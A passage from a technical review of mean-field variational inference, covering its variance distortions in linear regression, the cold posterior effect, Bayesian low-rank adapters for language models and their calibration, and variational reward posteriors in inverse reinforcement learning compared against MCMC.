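The weight wᵢₖ is the squared i-th component of eigenvector k, and the weights for each parameter add up to 1. The true marginal variance is the ordinary weighted mean of the same eigenvalues and weights. A harmonic mean is never larger than an ordinary one, so the mean-field variance is never larger than the true variance. In the example, both weights are one half, so the ordinary mean is 1 and the harmonic mean is 0.19.

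A harmonic mean also can't be smaller than the smallest number that goes into it, so every fitted variance is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue, and so is the fitted variance along any direction. The true variance equals that eigenvalue along the direction that the data determine best, so the mean-field fit either overstates the variance there or gets it exactly right.

Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field to true variance along each eigenvector, averaged over all n eigenvectors, is exactly 1. In the example, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. The researchers write that they have no intuitive explanation for this result, but the algebra is short. Matching the marginal precisions makes every diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹Ψ equal to 1, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is n. The trace is the same in any set of perpendicular axes, and along the eigenvectors it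 is the sum of the ratios.

A fit that understates the variance along some eigenvectors must therefore overstate it along others, and because no ratio is negative, it can't overstate the variance along any one eigenvector by more than a factor of n. But this balance applies to the ratios, not the variances themselves. In the example, total parameter variance is 2 under the posterior and 0.38 under the fit. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, average predictive variance is proportional to that total, so the mean-field fit is overconfident on average.

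### Why familiar inputs get too much variance

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two features always had the same value in the training data. The data then determine the sum of their two parameters but not how it divides between them, so the parameters have a strong negative correlation in the posterior. The prediction for a new input whose two features are equal depends only on that sum, and the mean-field fit overstates the sum's variance.

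With a spherical prior, this holds for any training inputs. The eigenvectors of the posterior are then the principal components of the inputs, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. The posterior variance is smallest along the first principal component, where the inputs vary most. Odgers and colleagues conclude that, for any input along that component, the mean-field fit either overstates the predictive variance or gets it exactly right.

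Their main theorem, Theorem 3.7, covers the whole training distribution. If test inputs are drawn at random from the training inputs, average predictive variance under the mean-field fit is at least as large as under the exact posterior. The proof uses the fact that XᵀX = σ²(Σ⁻¹ − αI), which gives

exact average = (σ²/N) × (n − α trace Σ)

mean-field average = (σ²/N) × (n − α trace Ψ)

The excess is therefore σ²α/N times the amount by which the fit understates the total parameter variance. The larger this shortfall, the more the fit overstates the average variance of familiar predictions.

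The formula also shows that the excess is small when the prior is very weak and the data inform every direction, because α trace Σ is then close to zero and the two averages nearly agree. As data of this kind accumulate with the number of parameters fixed, the average predictive variance also comes out right, although each parameter's variance stays too small by a constant factor. The excess is large when the prior alone constrains many directions, which is typical of models with more parameters than observations.

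Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, prove the same theorem differently and conjecture that their results extend beyond a spherical prior. The derivation above extends to independent parameters with unequal prior variances, but it fails when the prior correlates the parameters. For example, suppose two parameters have a prior correlation of 0.9, and the data are a few weakly informative observations whose two features are equal. The posterior then stays close to the prior, and the fit gives predictions for familiar inputs about a tenth of their true variance.

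The theorem concerns an average, so the fit may still understate the variance at particular training inputs. The theorem also assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise and prior variances are known.

### Cold and warm posteriors

A simple way to change the spread of a posterior is to raise it to a power and rescale it:

p_T(θ | data) ∝ p(θ | data)^(1/T)

T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the original, and a temperature above 1 gives a "warm" one. For a Gaussian posterior, the mean stays the same and the covariance becomes TΣ. The mean-field fit to it has covariance TΨ, so temperature multiplies every mean-field variance by the same factor, T. Tempering, a related method, applies the power only to the likelihood. This also moves the mean, so Odgers and colleagues prefer to cool the whole posterior when the aim is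 to match exact predictions.

One temperature can't correct variances that are too high for some inputs and too low for others. The clearest example is rank-one data, where every training input lies on one line through the origin. The data reduce the exact posterior's variance along that line and leave the prior variance unchanged in the other n − 1 directions. The table applies the formula from Odgers and colleagues to a prior variance of 1 and data that reduce the variance along the line to 0.01. Both inputs in the table have length 1, with the familiar one on the line and the unfamiliar one perpendicular to it.

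| Parameters | Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | familiar | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 0.5 |
| 2 | unfamiliar | 1 | 0.02 | about 50 |
| 1,024 | familiar | 0.01 | 0.91 | about 0.01 |
| 1,024 | unfamiliar | 1 | 0.91 | about 1.1 |

With two parameters, the mean-field fit doubles the familiar variance and makes the unfamiliar variance 50 times too small. With 1,024 parameters, it makes the familiar variance 91 times too large, while the unfamiliar variance is nearly right. The 1,023 uninformed directions dominate the harmonic mean, so the fitted variances stay close to the prior variance. The ratios of fitted to correct variance still average 1, because one ratio of 91 offsets 1,023 ratios of 0.91.

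Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field predictive variance approaches the prior's as the number of parameters grows, provided the inputs keep a fixed length. If every added feature instead varies as much as the existing ones, the inputs get longer and more informative, and the mean-field variance settles below the prior's. Its ratio to the exact variance along the line still grows with the number of parameters.

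They also simulated rank-one data with 2 and 1,024 parameters, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the actual outcome. On familiar test inputs, a temperature below 1 gave the best score at both sizes. Cooling helped only a little with 2 parameters but a lot with 1,024, where the best temperature was much lower and the uncooled fit was almost indistinguishable from the prior. That uncooled fit scored far worse than a point estimate that ignored parameter uncertainty.

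On inputs perpendicular to the training data, the fit with 2 parameters did better at temperatures above 1. With 1,024 parameters, the best temperature was about 1 because the mean-field variance was already close to the prior variance, which is the correct value for these inputs. Mean-field fits therefore need not understate variance on unfamiliar inputs, and in this extreme case the understatement almost disappears.

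On familiar inputs, setting the temperature too low did much less harm than setting it too high. Cooling to zero leaves the point estimate, with zero variance, and when the data are informative the exact variance is much closer to zero than to the prior variance. A developer who tunes the temperature only on familiar data would therefore see little harm from cooling too far, though the resulting predictions could be badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

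### From straight lines to curves and real data

Linear regression can fit curves if the inputs first pass through a set of fixed functions. Odgers and colleagues fitted the curve sinc(x) twice, once with 16 overlapping bell-shaped functions and once with 1,024. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions in both cases. The mean-field predictions matched the exact ones well with 16 functions but had far too much variance with 1,024. Lower temperatures corrected this.

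The same authors then used several regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning test data, with 500 functions per model. They sorted each data set by one feature, set aside part of the range as an unfamiliar test set, and divided the rest at random into a training set and a familiar test set, repeating this for 15 splits. Because the model is linear in its parameters, they could calculate the exact posterior and search 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to those of the exact posterior. They measured closeness in five ways, including both directions of the KL divergence.

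On the training and familiar test sets, the best temperature was below 1 for every data set and every measure. It was always higher on the unfamiliar test sets than on the familiar ones, and often above 1 when predictions were compared one input at a time. Because the comparison is with the exact posterior, these results are stronger evidence than improved test scores would be, since a colder posterior can raise a test score simply by compensating for a bad model.

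In these experiments, Odgers and colleagues chose the noise and prior variances by maximising the exact evidence, which is rarely possible in a large model. Harvey and colleagues studied choosing the noise variance and the signal amplitude (a factor that scales the whole prediction) by maximising the ELBO instead. The update for the noise variance adds the average squared error to the average predictive variance on the training inputs. A mean-field fit overstates this predictive variance, so it attributes too much of the data to noise. It also sets the signal amplitude too low.

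With the noise set too high and the signal too low, the fitted curve also follows the training data less closely than it should. This is consistent with the theorems on when mean-field inference finds the right centre, because they assume a fixed posterior, while here each update changes the posterior that the next fit approximates. Harvey and colleagues confirmed the bias on simulated datasets of 20 observations with 1,024 features, and found that it shrank with more data.

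Harvey and colleagues also show that variational approximations can overstate or understate average predictive variance on the training inputs, even on the same data, depending on the family of approximations. A covariance made of a low-rank matrix (one that allows variation in only a few directions) plus a freely fitted diagonal captures some correlations but still overstates this variance. If the diagonal is fixed at a tiny value instead, the approximation understates the variance because it has almost no uncertainty outside those few directions. They know of no practical use for this second family.

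An even simpler approximation gives all parameters one shared variance. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, prove for a regression model that this variance approaches the prior variance as the number of parameters grows and the amount of data stays fixed. They propose giving the likelihood term in the ELBO more weight, multiplying it by the ratio of parameters to observations. On a regression with 20 observations and 1,024 parameters, the reweighted fit approximated the exact predictive variance well near the data but understated it further away.

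### Whether this explains cold posteriors in neural networks

Neural networks often predict better at temperatures below 1, which Wenzel and colleagues named the cold posterior effect in 2020. The effect is puzzling because an exact posterior from a correct model should already give the best predictions on average. Odgers and colleagues propose, as a partial explanation, that a mean-field fit has too much variance on familiar inputs and that cooling removes the excess. In their regressions, this happens even when the model and the prior are correct.

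The explanation can't account for the original finding, because Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior by MCMC instead of fitting a factorised approximation. Other proposed causes include unsuitable priors, a likelihood that misdescribes carefully labelled data, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that none of this work had completely explained the effect. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong model or prior produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it follows the training data too loosely. This is compatible with Odgers and colleagues' account, in which the approximation causes the underfitting.

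*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image-classification benchmarks, without data augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. The effect was weaker for methods that train a group of networks and push them to differ from each other. Switching between four simple families of priors made little difference.

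One would expect this pattern if factorisation causes part of the effect, but the experiment had no reference posterior to show that the mean-field variances were too large. It also didn't include temperatures above 1, so it can't test the prediction about unfamiliar inputs. The two mean-field methods had the weakest results even at their best temperatures, which suggests that excess variance was not their only problem.

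Odgers and colleagues ran one small network experiment. They used IVON, a mean-field optimiser designed for deep networks, to train two networks of depth 2, with widths of 16 and 512, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, and the wider network had much wider credible intervals. This shows that the fitted variance grew with width, but not that it was too large, because there was no exact posterior to compare it with. Odgers and colleagues call the extension to deep learning a conjecture in their conference slides. Earlier network studies by Foong and by Coker had each reported one side of the pattern.

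### What is wrong with "variational inference is overconfident"

Wang and Blei state the usual claim that "mean field variational inference underestimates posterior variance." This is a fair summary for single parameters, but it doesn't generalize to predictions or to every variational family.

Whether mean-field inference understates variance depends on which variance is measured. When the posterior is Gaussian, mean-field inference under the reverse KL never overstates the variance of a parameter. But in linear regression with a spherical prior, its average predictive variance over the training inputs is always at least as large as the exact value. If it overstates the variance along one eigenvector of the posterior covariance, it understates the variance along another, so inputs unlike the training data can get too little predictive variance. The size of this shortfall depends on how many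 directions in parameter space the data provide no information about.

Networks sometimes show the same overconfidence on new inputs. On a two-dimensional classification problem, *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) found that a mean-field network behaved reasonably overall but tended to be too confident away from the data.

The same algebra applies approximately to a Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features, provided its posterior is close to Gaussian. Each training comparison is weighted by P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first answer. The mean-field fit then overstates the weighted average variance of the reward differences it was trained on. A check on held-out comparisons of the same kind could therefore show that the model is too uncertain, even if it is too confident about the unusual answers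 that appear once a system is optimised against it.

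## Experiments: neural networks and fine-tuned language models

Unlike linear regression, neural networks have no formula for the exact posterior, so checking a mean-field fit takes either a proof or a very long sampling run. Between 2020 and 2022, three research groups produced such proofs or sampling runs for networks that are small by present standards. More recently, researchers have computed approximate posteriors for language models and judged them mostly by how well the predicted probabilities match the share of correct answers.

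### Small networks, 2020 to 2022

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Foong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. They proved that a factorised Gaussian over the weights limits the network's predictive variance between two groups of data. Suppose two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and a third input on the line is closer to the origin than either. The predictive variance at the third input can't exceed the sum of the variances at the other two. If the training data form a cluster at each outer point and the variance is low at both, it must also be fairly low in the gap, even though there are no data there.

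The exact posterior has no such limit. For deeper networks, the same authors proved that some factorised posterior can produce nearly any pattern of means and variances. In their experiments, though, variational inference could still find posteriors with too little uncertainty in the gap.

Coker and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that nearly the opposite failure can occur. Their theorem covers regression with constant Gaussian noise and odd activation functions such as tanh, where flipping the input's sign flips the output's sign. As the hidden layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior, so their centre is as wrong as their spread. This resembles the many-parameter regressions of Odgers and colleagues, whose two small IVON networks also became less certain with width. Coker and colleagues'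 theorem does not extend to every activation function, and its bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) provided a reference for larger networks, including image classifiers, by sampling their posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses gradients to make long moves. They used the full training set at every step and ran the computation on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Ensembles gave predictions closer to the sampled ones than mean-field inference did. This is direct evidence that mean-field predictions differ from those of the posterior, but it concerns predicted probabilities rather than the variance of each weight.

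In those runs, the sampled posterior showed little cold posterior effect without data augmentation. Cheng and colleagues later found a pronounced effect in mean-field networks, also without augmentation. The networks and priors differed, but the contrast fits the idea that factorisation causes part of the effect. The sampled posterior also did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, so a method that does well on unfamiliar data is not necessarily close to the posterior.

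### A posterior over a low-rank adapter

Language models have too many weights for a posterior over all of them, so researchers put the posterior on a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the correction's two matrices together contain 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer.

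*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known mean-field method for these adapters. It gives each entry of A an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. It minimises the reverse KL by taking gradient steps on the ELBO, drawing a new random A at each step. To make a prediction, users typically draw ten versions of A and average the resulting probabilities.

B gets no distribution. LoRA starts B at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the original model, and Wang and colleagues argue that random noise in both matrices would make early training fluctuate too much. Results in *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) support this argument. On a small set of two-choice questions, Llama-2-7B reached only 56.5% accuracy when fine-tuned with Bayes by Backprop, an older mean-field algorithm, against 68.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

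Fixing B also removes many directions in the posterior that only the prior constrains, provided B's columns are linearly independent. These directions arise in a posterior over both matrices because, for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix G, replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA leaves the product BA unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. Fixing B also removes all uncertainty about B.

BLoB treats the entries of A as independent, but two weights in the same column of W depend on the same entries of A, so they are correlated. Weights in different columns or layers are uncorrelated. The Gaussian formula for mean-field variance applies to the entries of A, but not directly to the entries of W.

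Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, obtain the variances from the optimiser instead. Their method, IVON-LoRA, covers both A and B. IVON draws weights from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient there, and uses the gradient and the random draw to update a running estimate of the curvature h for each weight. The curvature sets the step size, much as in the standard optimiser AdamW, and also gives the variance:

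v = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior, and λ is the effective number of training examples. For a Gaussian posterior with λ equal to the actual number of examples, the denominator is the diagonal entry of the precision matrix, so v is the mean-field variance derived earlier. Sampling and updating add about 1.5 milliseconds to a 167-millisecond training step.

### Accuracy and calibration error

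Most of these studies use the same six sets of short questions: two sizes of WinoGrande (choosing the word that fills a blank), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (science) and BoolQ (yes or no). Besides accuracy, they report expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by the probability the model gave its chosen answer. They find the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If the answers in a bin have an average probability of 90% and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points.

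Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B five times on each dataset. They also took adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested them on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. The table gives averages over the six datasets and then over the five college subjects, all in per cent or percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | College accuracy | College ECE |
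|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (AdamW) | 79.5 | 18.7 | 42.1 | 34.2 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 41.2 | 16.2 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 12.0 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 42.4 | 13.1 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 41.8 | 12.0 |
| Laplace, Kronecker | 79.2 | 8.2 | 42.1 | 11.9 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 42.1 | 8.4 |

Both mean-field methods greatly reduce calibration error, but much of the reduction doesn't come from the posterior's spread. The "mean only" rows use a single set of weights, with no variance. On the college questions, IVON-LoRA lowers ECE from 34.2 to 13.1 with the mean alone, and sampling from the posterior lowers it by only another 1.1 points. Training with noisy weights evidently produces a mean whose predictions are less overconfident. IVON-LoRA also sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances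 to zero after training, which improves calibration further. Sampling improves calibration more for BLoB, but it lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on the six datasets.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, tested how few random quantities are enough. Their method, ScalaBL, inserts a diagonal matrix between B and A and makes only its entries random, eight per adapted layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL has 456 variances, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. Average ECE over the six datasets was 10.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and nearly the same for the two very different posteriors, at 3.7 for BLoB and 4.0 for ScalaBL.

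The advantage shrank on a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary fine-tuning had an average ECE of 5.1, against 4.0 for BLoB, 4.4 for ScalaBL and 4.1 for an ensemble of three adapters. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of the six datasets but required three times as much training.

The six datasets may also be a poor test. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that adds images, logic circuits and tests of data selection. The paper reports that fine-tuning hardly changes accuracy on several of the older datasets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases, a Bayesian adapter mostly recalibrates the base model's existing predictions.

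Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, can also lower expected calibration error (ECE). It rescales a fine-tuned model's output scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, and uses no distribution over the weights. This temperature is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 20.9 to 5.6 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 10.5 to 4.2 with Qwen3-1.7B. BLoB's ECE was 5.2 with the smaller model and 4.6 with the larger.

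On Qwen3-8B, the Bayesian adapters did beat point estimates on the uncertainty measures when the training set was small. The same benchmark includes versions of WinoGrande with 160, 640, 2,558 and 10,234 training questions, and the methods' results converged as the number of questions grew. This is expected of any sensible posterior, since its variance shrinks as data accumulate, so the convergence doesn't show that the variance was right at any of the four sizes.

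### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration gets worse on unfamiliar questions, where the linear theory allows a mean-field posterior to be too certain. In Cong and colleagues' tests, BLoB's ECE was 3.8 on OpenBookQA and averaged 12.0 on the college subjects. The ECE of ordinary fine-tuning also rose, from 16.3 to 34.2, and every method's accuracy roughly halved. The centre of the posterior was worse on these questions, so the rise in BLoB's ECE can't be attributed to understated variance.

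Adding noise to the input gives a cleaner shift because the question stays the same. The Gym experiments added increasing noise to radiology images and asked a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about them. At the highest noise level, point estimates still assigned high confidence to wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace approximations were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. Using these posteriors is therefore better than using none on corrupted images, but a posterior with half the correct variance might also pass this test.

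### Posteriors with correlations

The two Laplace rows in the table come close to a direct test of factorisation, since both approximations are centred on the AdamW weights. The Kronecker version keeps a compressed form of the correlations between weights in the same layer. The diagonal version drops these correlations and sets each variance to one over the curvature, as a mean-field fit to a Gaussian would.

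Dropping the correlations raised average ECE from 8.2 to 19.9 on the six datasets but lowered it from 11.9 to 8.4 on the college subjects. Part of the rise must come from underconfidence. On ARC-Easy, the diagonal version got 80.5% of the questions right and had an ECE of 34.5. Overconfidence could account for at most 19.5 points of that, because a model that gave every answer a probability of 100% would overstate its accuracy by only its error rate. At least 15 points must therefore come from answers that were right more often than their probabilities implied. The linear theory predicts this underconfidence for familiar inputs when a fit ignores correlations.

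This is still weak evidence. The Kronecker version is itself an approximation, and it too was somewhat underconfident on ARC-Easy. Laplace results also vary widely between papers. For Llama-2-7B on ARC-Easy, Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 3.4 with the Kronecker version, while *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.9 with a Laplace posterior over the adapter. Differences in set-up can evidently matter more than the choice of posterior.

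Lin and colleagues' own method, Bayesian-LoRA, drops the mean-field assumption within each adapter matrix but still treats different layers as independent. It starts from a 9 × 9 matrix of independent Gaussians and passes it through a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation that can turn a simple distribution into a complicated one with correlations. Further linear maps turn the result into A or B.

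On familiar questions, this flexibility made little difference to calibration. Average ECE over the six datasets was 5.0 for Bayesian-LoRA and 5.1 for BLoB, and each was better on three of them. On OpenBookQA, removing the flow raised ECE only from 5.7 to 5.8 but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On four unfamiliar subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health), average ECE was 15.2 for Bayesian-LoRA, 19.2 for BLoB and 18.2 for temperature scaling.

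A gain that appears only on unfamiliar inputs is consistent with mean-field posteriors being too narrow there. However, besides its correlations, Bayesian-LoRA differs from BLoB in making B random as well as A, and Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions whatever the posterior.

They also fine-tuned two larger models on competition mathematics. On Qwen2.5-14B, ECE was 12.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, 8.4 for BLoB and 5.8 for Bayesian-LoRA. BLoB was 2.6 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gaps in ECE were smaller, with ECEs of 9.0, 7.2 and 6.3 respectively.

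### Why a low calibration error does not validate the variance

ECE scores the averaged probability, and many combinations of centre and spread give the same average. Suppose a model's log-odds for "yes" have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance s². The average probability is then approximately

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

A logit with mean 2 and no variance gives a 0.88 probability of "yes", as does one with mean 3 and variance 3.2. If 88% of such answers are "yes", both score equally well on ECE. But if the exact posterior variance is 1 and the fitted mean of 3 is too high, the correct variance gives a probability of 0.93, which scores worse than the inflated variance of 3.2. A developer who tunes the variance to minimise ECE would therefore choose the wrong value, because it compensates for the error in the mean.

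The usual baseline is a badly overconfident point estimate, so almost anything that flattens its probabilities will improve expected calibration error (ECE), including a posterior whose variance is far too small. Temperature scaling improves ECE without using a posterior at all.

C-LoRA also shows that ECE is poor evidence about parameter variance, because a method can improve it without modelling parameter uncertainty. C-LoRA places a small random matrix between B and A, and a small network computes that matrix's mean and variance separately for each input. Rahmati and colleagues designed it to represent noise in the answers rather than uncertainty due to limited data, and they don't place a distribution over the small network's own weights. Yet on Llama-2-7B it had a lower ECE than BLoB on four of the six datasets, though on ARC-Easy the difference was only 0.02 points. Rahmati and colleagues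 acknowledge that such measures give "only an indirect view" of uncertainty quality.

After training, Cong and colleagues divided all of IVON-LoRA's variances by 2, 5 or 10 and tested it again on the college subjects. Average ECE was 12.0 with the original variances and 11.9 with variances a tenth as large, so a tenfold understatement of every variance would not show up on this test.

Another problem is that the training objectives often target something other than the ordinary posterior. IVON-LoRA does so if λ differs from the number of training examples. Cong and colleagues set λ to 500,000 for the small version of WinoGrande, which has 640 training questions. This corresponds to a posterior temperature of about 0.0013. For the same curvature and weight decay, every variance is about 780 times smaller than at λ = 640, and every standard deviation about 28 times smaller. Cong and colleagues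 chose λ empirically, and a colder posterior can make training more stable, but the resulting spread does not estimate the uncertainty that remains after training on 640 questions.

ScalaBL appears to err the other way. Its published loss is the average loss per example plus the KL term, whose weight rises to at most 0.1. On that scale, the ordinary ELBO would weight the KL term by one over the number of examples, or 0.0016 for 640 questions. Unless the code rescales the terms elsewhere, the maximum weight would be right for a dataset of only ten examples. Another method in the Gym, Training-Free Bayesianization, sets its spread by adding as much noise to a finished adapter as it can without raising the training loss beyond a fixed tolerance. In all three cases, a setting the developer chooses largely determines the variance.

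Active learning depends more directly on the posterior. In the Gym's version, the model starts with 10 labelled questions and repeatedly acquires labels for the 10 on which its posterior samples disagree most. Most of the Bayesian adapters reached a better log-likelihood than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, and BLoB did about as well as dropout sampling. But this tests how a posterior ranks questions, not the size of its variance. When the variances are small, multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the ranking nearly unchanged.

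None of these language-model studies appears to compare its adapter posterior with a long MCMC run. Rahmati and colleagues say that sampling millions of LoRA weights would take too much computation. Sampling ScalaBL's 456 random quantities, with A and B held fixed, would be more manageable, since Margossian and Saul obtained reference variances for a model with 305 parameters. Each sampling step would still need a pass through the language model for every training question, and the result would not measure the uncertainty in A and B.

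## Reward learning: which approximate posteriors are used and how well they are calibrated

Researchers have compared variational posteriors with long MCMC runs on small problems where an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations. One variational method did badly and another did well, but the bad result has a different cause from the mean-field shrinkage derived above. Language-model developers use reward models trained on preferences, and published tests of these models mostly score predicted preferences instead of posterior variances.

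### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward of each state from the actions an expert chooses. Many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who always walks to the exit may like the exit or dislike every other room. A posterior over rewards includes all these explanations, weighted by how well they fit the behaviour.

In the usual likelihood, an expert in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step of delay. With two actions, this likelihood is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to Q-values multiplied by β.

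Computing Q-values from rewards means solving a planning problem, and a sampler that proposes rewards must solve it again for every proposal. Going the other way takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average over next states s′ of [the largest Q(s′, a′)]

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, an MCMC sampler based on this formula. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, converts them to rewards, then evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood on the Q-values. On a nine-square gridworld, its samples matched those of PolicyWalk, an older sampler that computes Q-values from rewards by planning. On 144 squares, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample and PolicyWalk took 246 seconds. ValueWalk can therefore supply reference posteriors for small problems.

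### AVRIL

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, a much faster variational method. A neural network takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over that state's reward. AVRIL doesn't model covariances between the rewards of different states, so its approximate posterior is mean-field over rewards.

Chan and van der Schaar start from the reverse KL and the ELBO. The ELBO, however, requires the Q-values that go with every reward drawn from q, which would bring the planning problem back. They therefore train a second network that holds a single set of Q-values, and tie it to the reward distribution with an extra term:

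objective = log-likelihood under the single set of Q-values − KL(q||prior) + λ log q(rewards implied by those Q-values)

This substitution changes what determines the variance. An ordinary ELBO averages the log-likelihood over q, so a q that is too wide fits the data badly, and the data limit its width. In AVRIL's objective, the likelihood does not depend on q at all. Take one state and action with a prior variance of 1, and suppose that the mean of q equals the implied reward. The terms that contain the fitted variance v are then

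½ (1 − λ) log v − ½ v

When the mean and the implied reward agree, the objective has its maximum at v = 1 − λ if λ is below 1. If λ is 1 or more, the objective keeps rising as v shrinks to zero. The developer's choice of λ therefore sets the variance, regardless of the amount of evidence. The fitted variance is larger if the mean and the implied reward disagree.

Most of Chan and van der Schaar's tests concern behaviour. They measured how well AVRIL's policy matched doctors' decisions in intensive-care records and how much reward it earned in three simulated control tasks. They also mapped the standard deviation of the reward across a gridworld, and it was highest in squares the expert rarely visited. That is the right pattern, but without a reference posterior the map can't show whether the standard deviations were the right size.

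### AVRIL against MCMC

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL and ValueWalk the same 50 demonstration steps on the nine-square grid. AVRIL's posteriors for some squares were so narrow that they had to be plotted on a reward axis about four times finer than ValueWalk's. The true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posteriors. On the three control tasks, the researchers compared the methods only on the rewards earned, the likelihood of held-out expert actions and the entropy of the predicted actions. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train on these tasks, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

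Two years later, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated 100 random 64-square gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations, and compared AVRIL and their own variational method, QVIRL, with ValueWalk. They set AVRIL's λ to the value that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids. The distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one posterior into the other.

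| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Expert's action probability inside 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (MCMC) | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 1.70 |

ValueWalk's coverage of the rewards is slightly low, possibly because the researchers turned the highest-reward squares into exits. The location of the exits is therefore evidence about the rewards, which the prior doesn't account for.

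If AVRIL's intervals were centred correctly, coverage of 52.1% would imply that its standard deviations were about 43% of the correct size. But its means were also biased towards the prior mean, so narrow intervals explain only part of the shortfall in coverage.

A nine-square grid with a wide prior gave a more extreme result. With λ at 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced AVRIL's standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares, while lowering λ to 0.1 made the posterior roughly match the prior. The one-state calculation above predicts both the return to the prior and the collapse, but it puts the collapse at λ = 1. The collapse would occur at a lower λ if the code applied the λ term once for each of the five actions but the KL term only once per square.

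Bajgar and colleagues attribute the missing variance to AVRIL's single set of Q-values, and the algebra supports this explanation. In a true mean-field fit, the variance would depend on the data. AVRIL's 52.1% therefore shows that a variational reward posterior can be badly overconfident, but it doesn't measure how much a mean-field approximation shrinks the variance.

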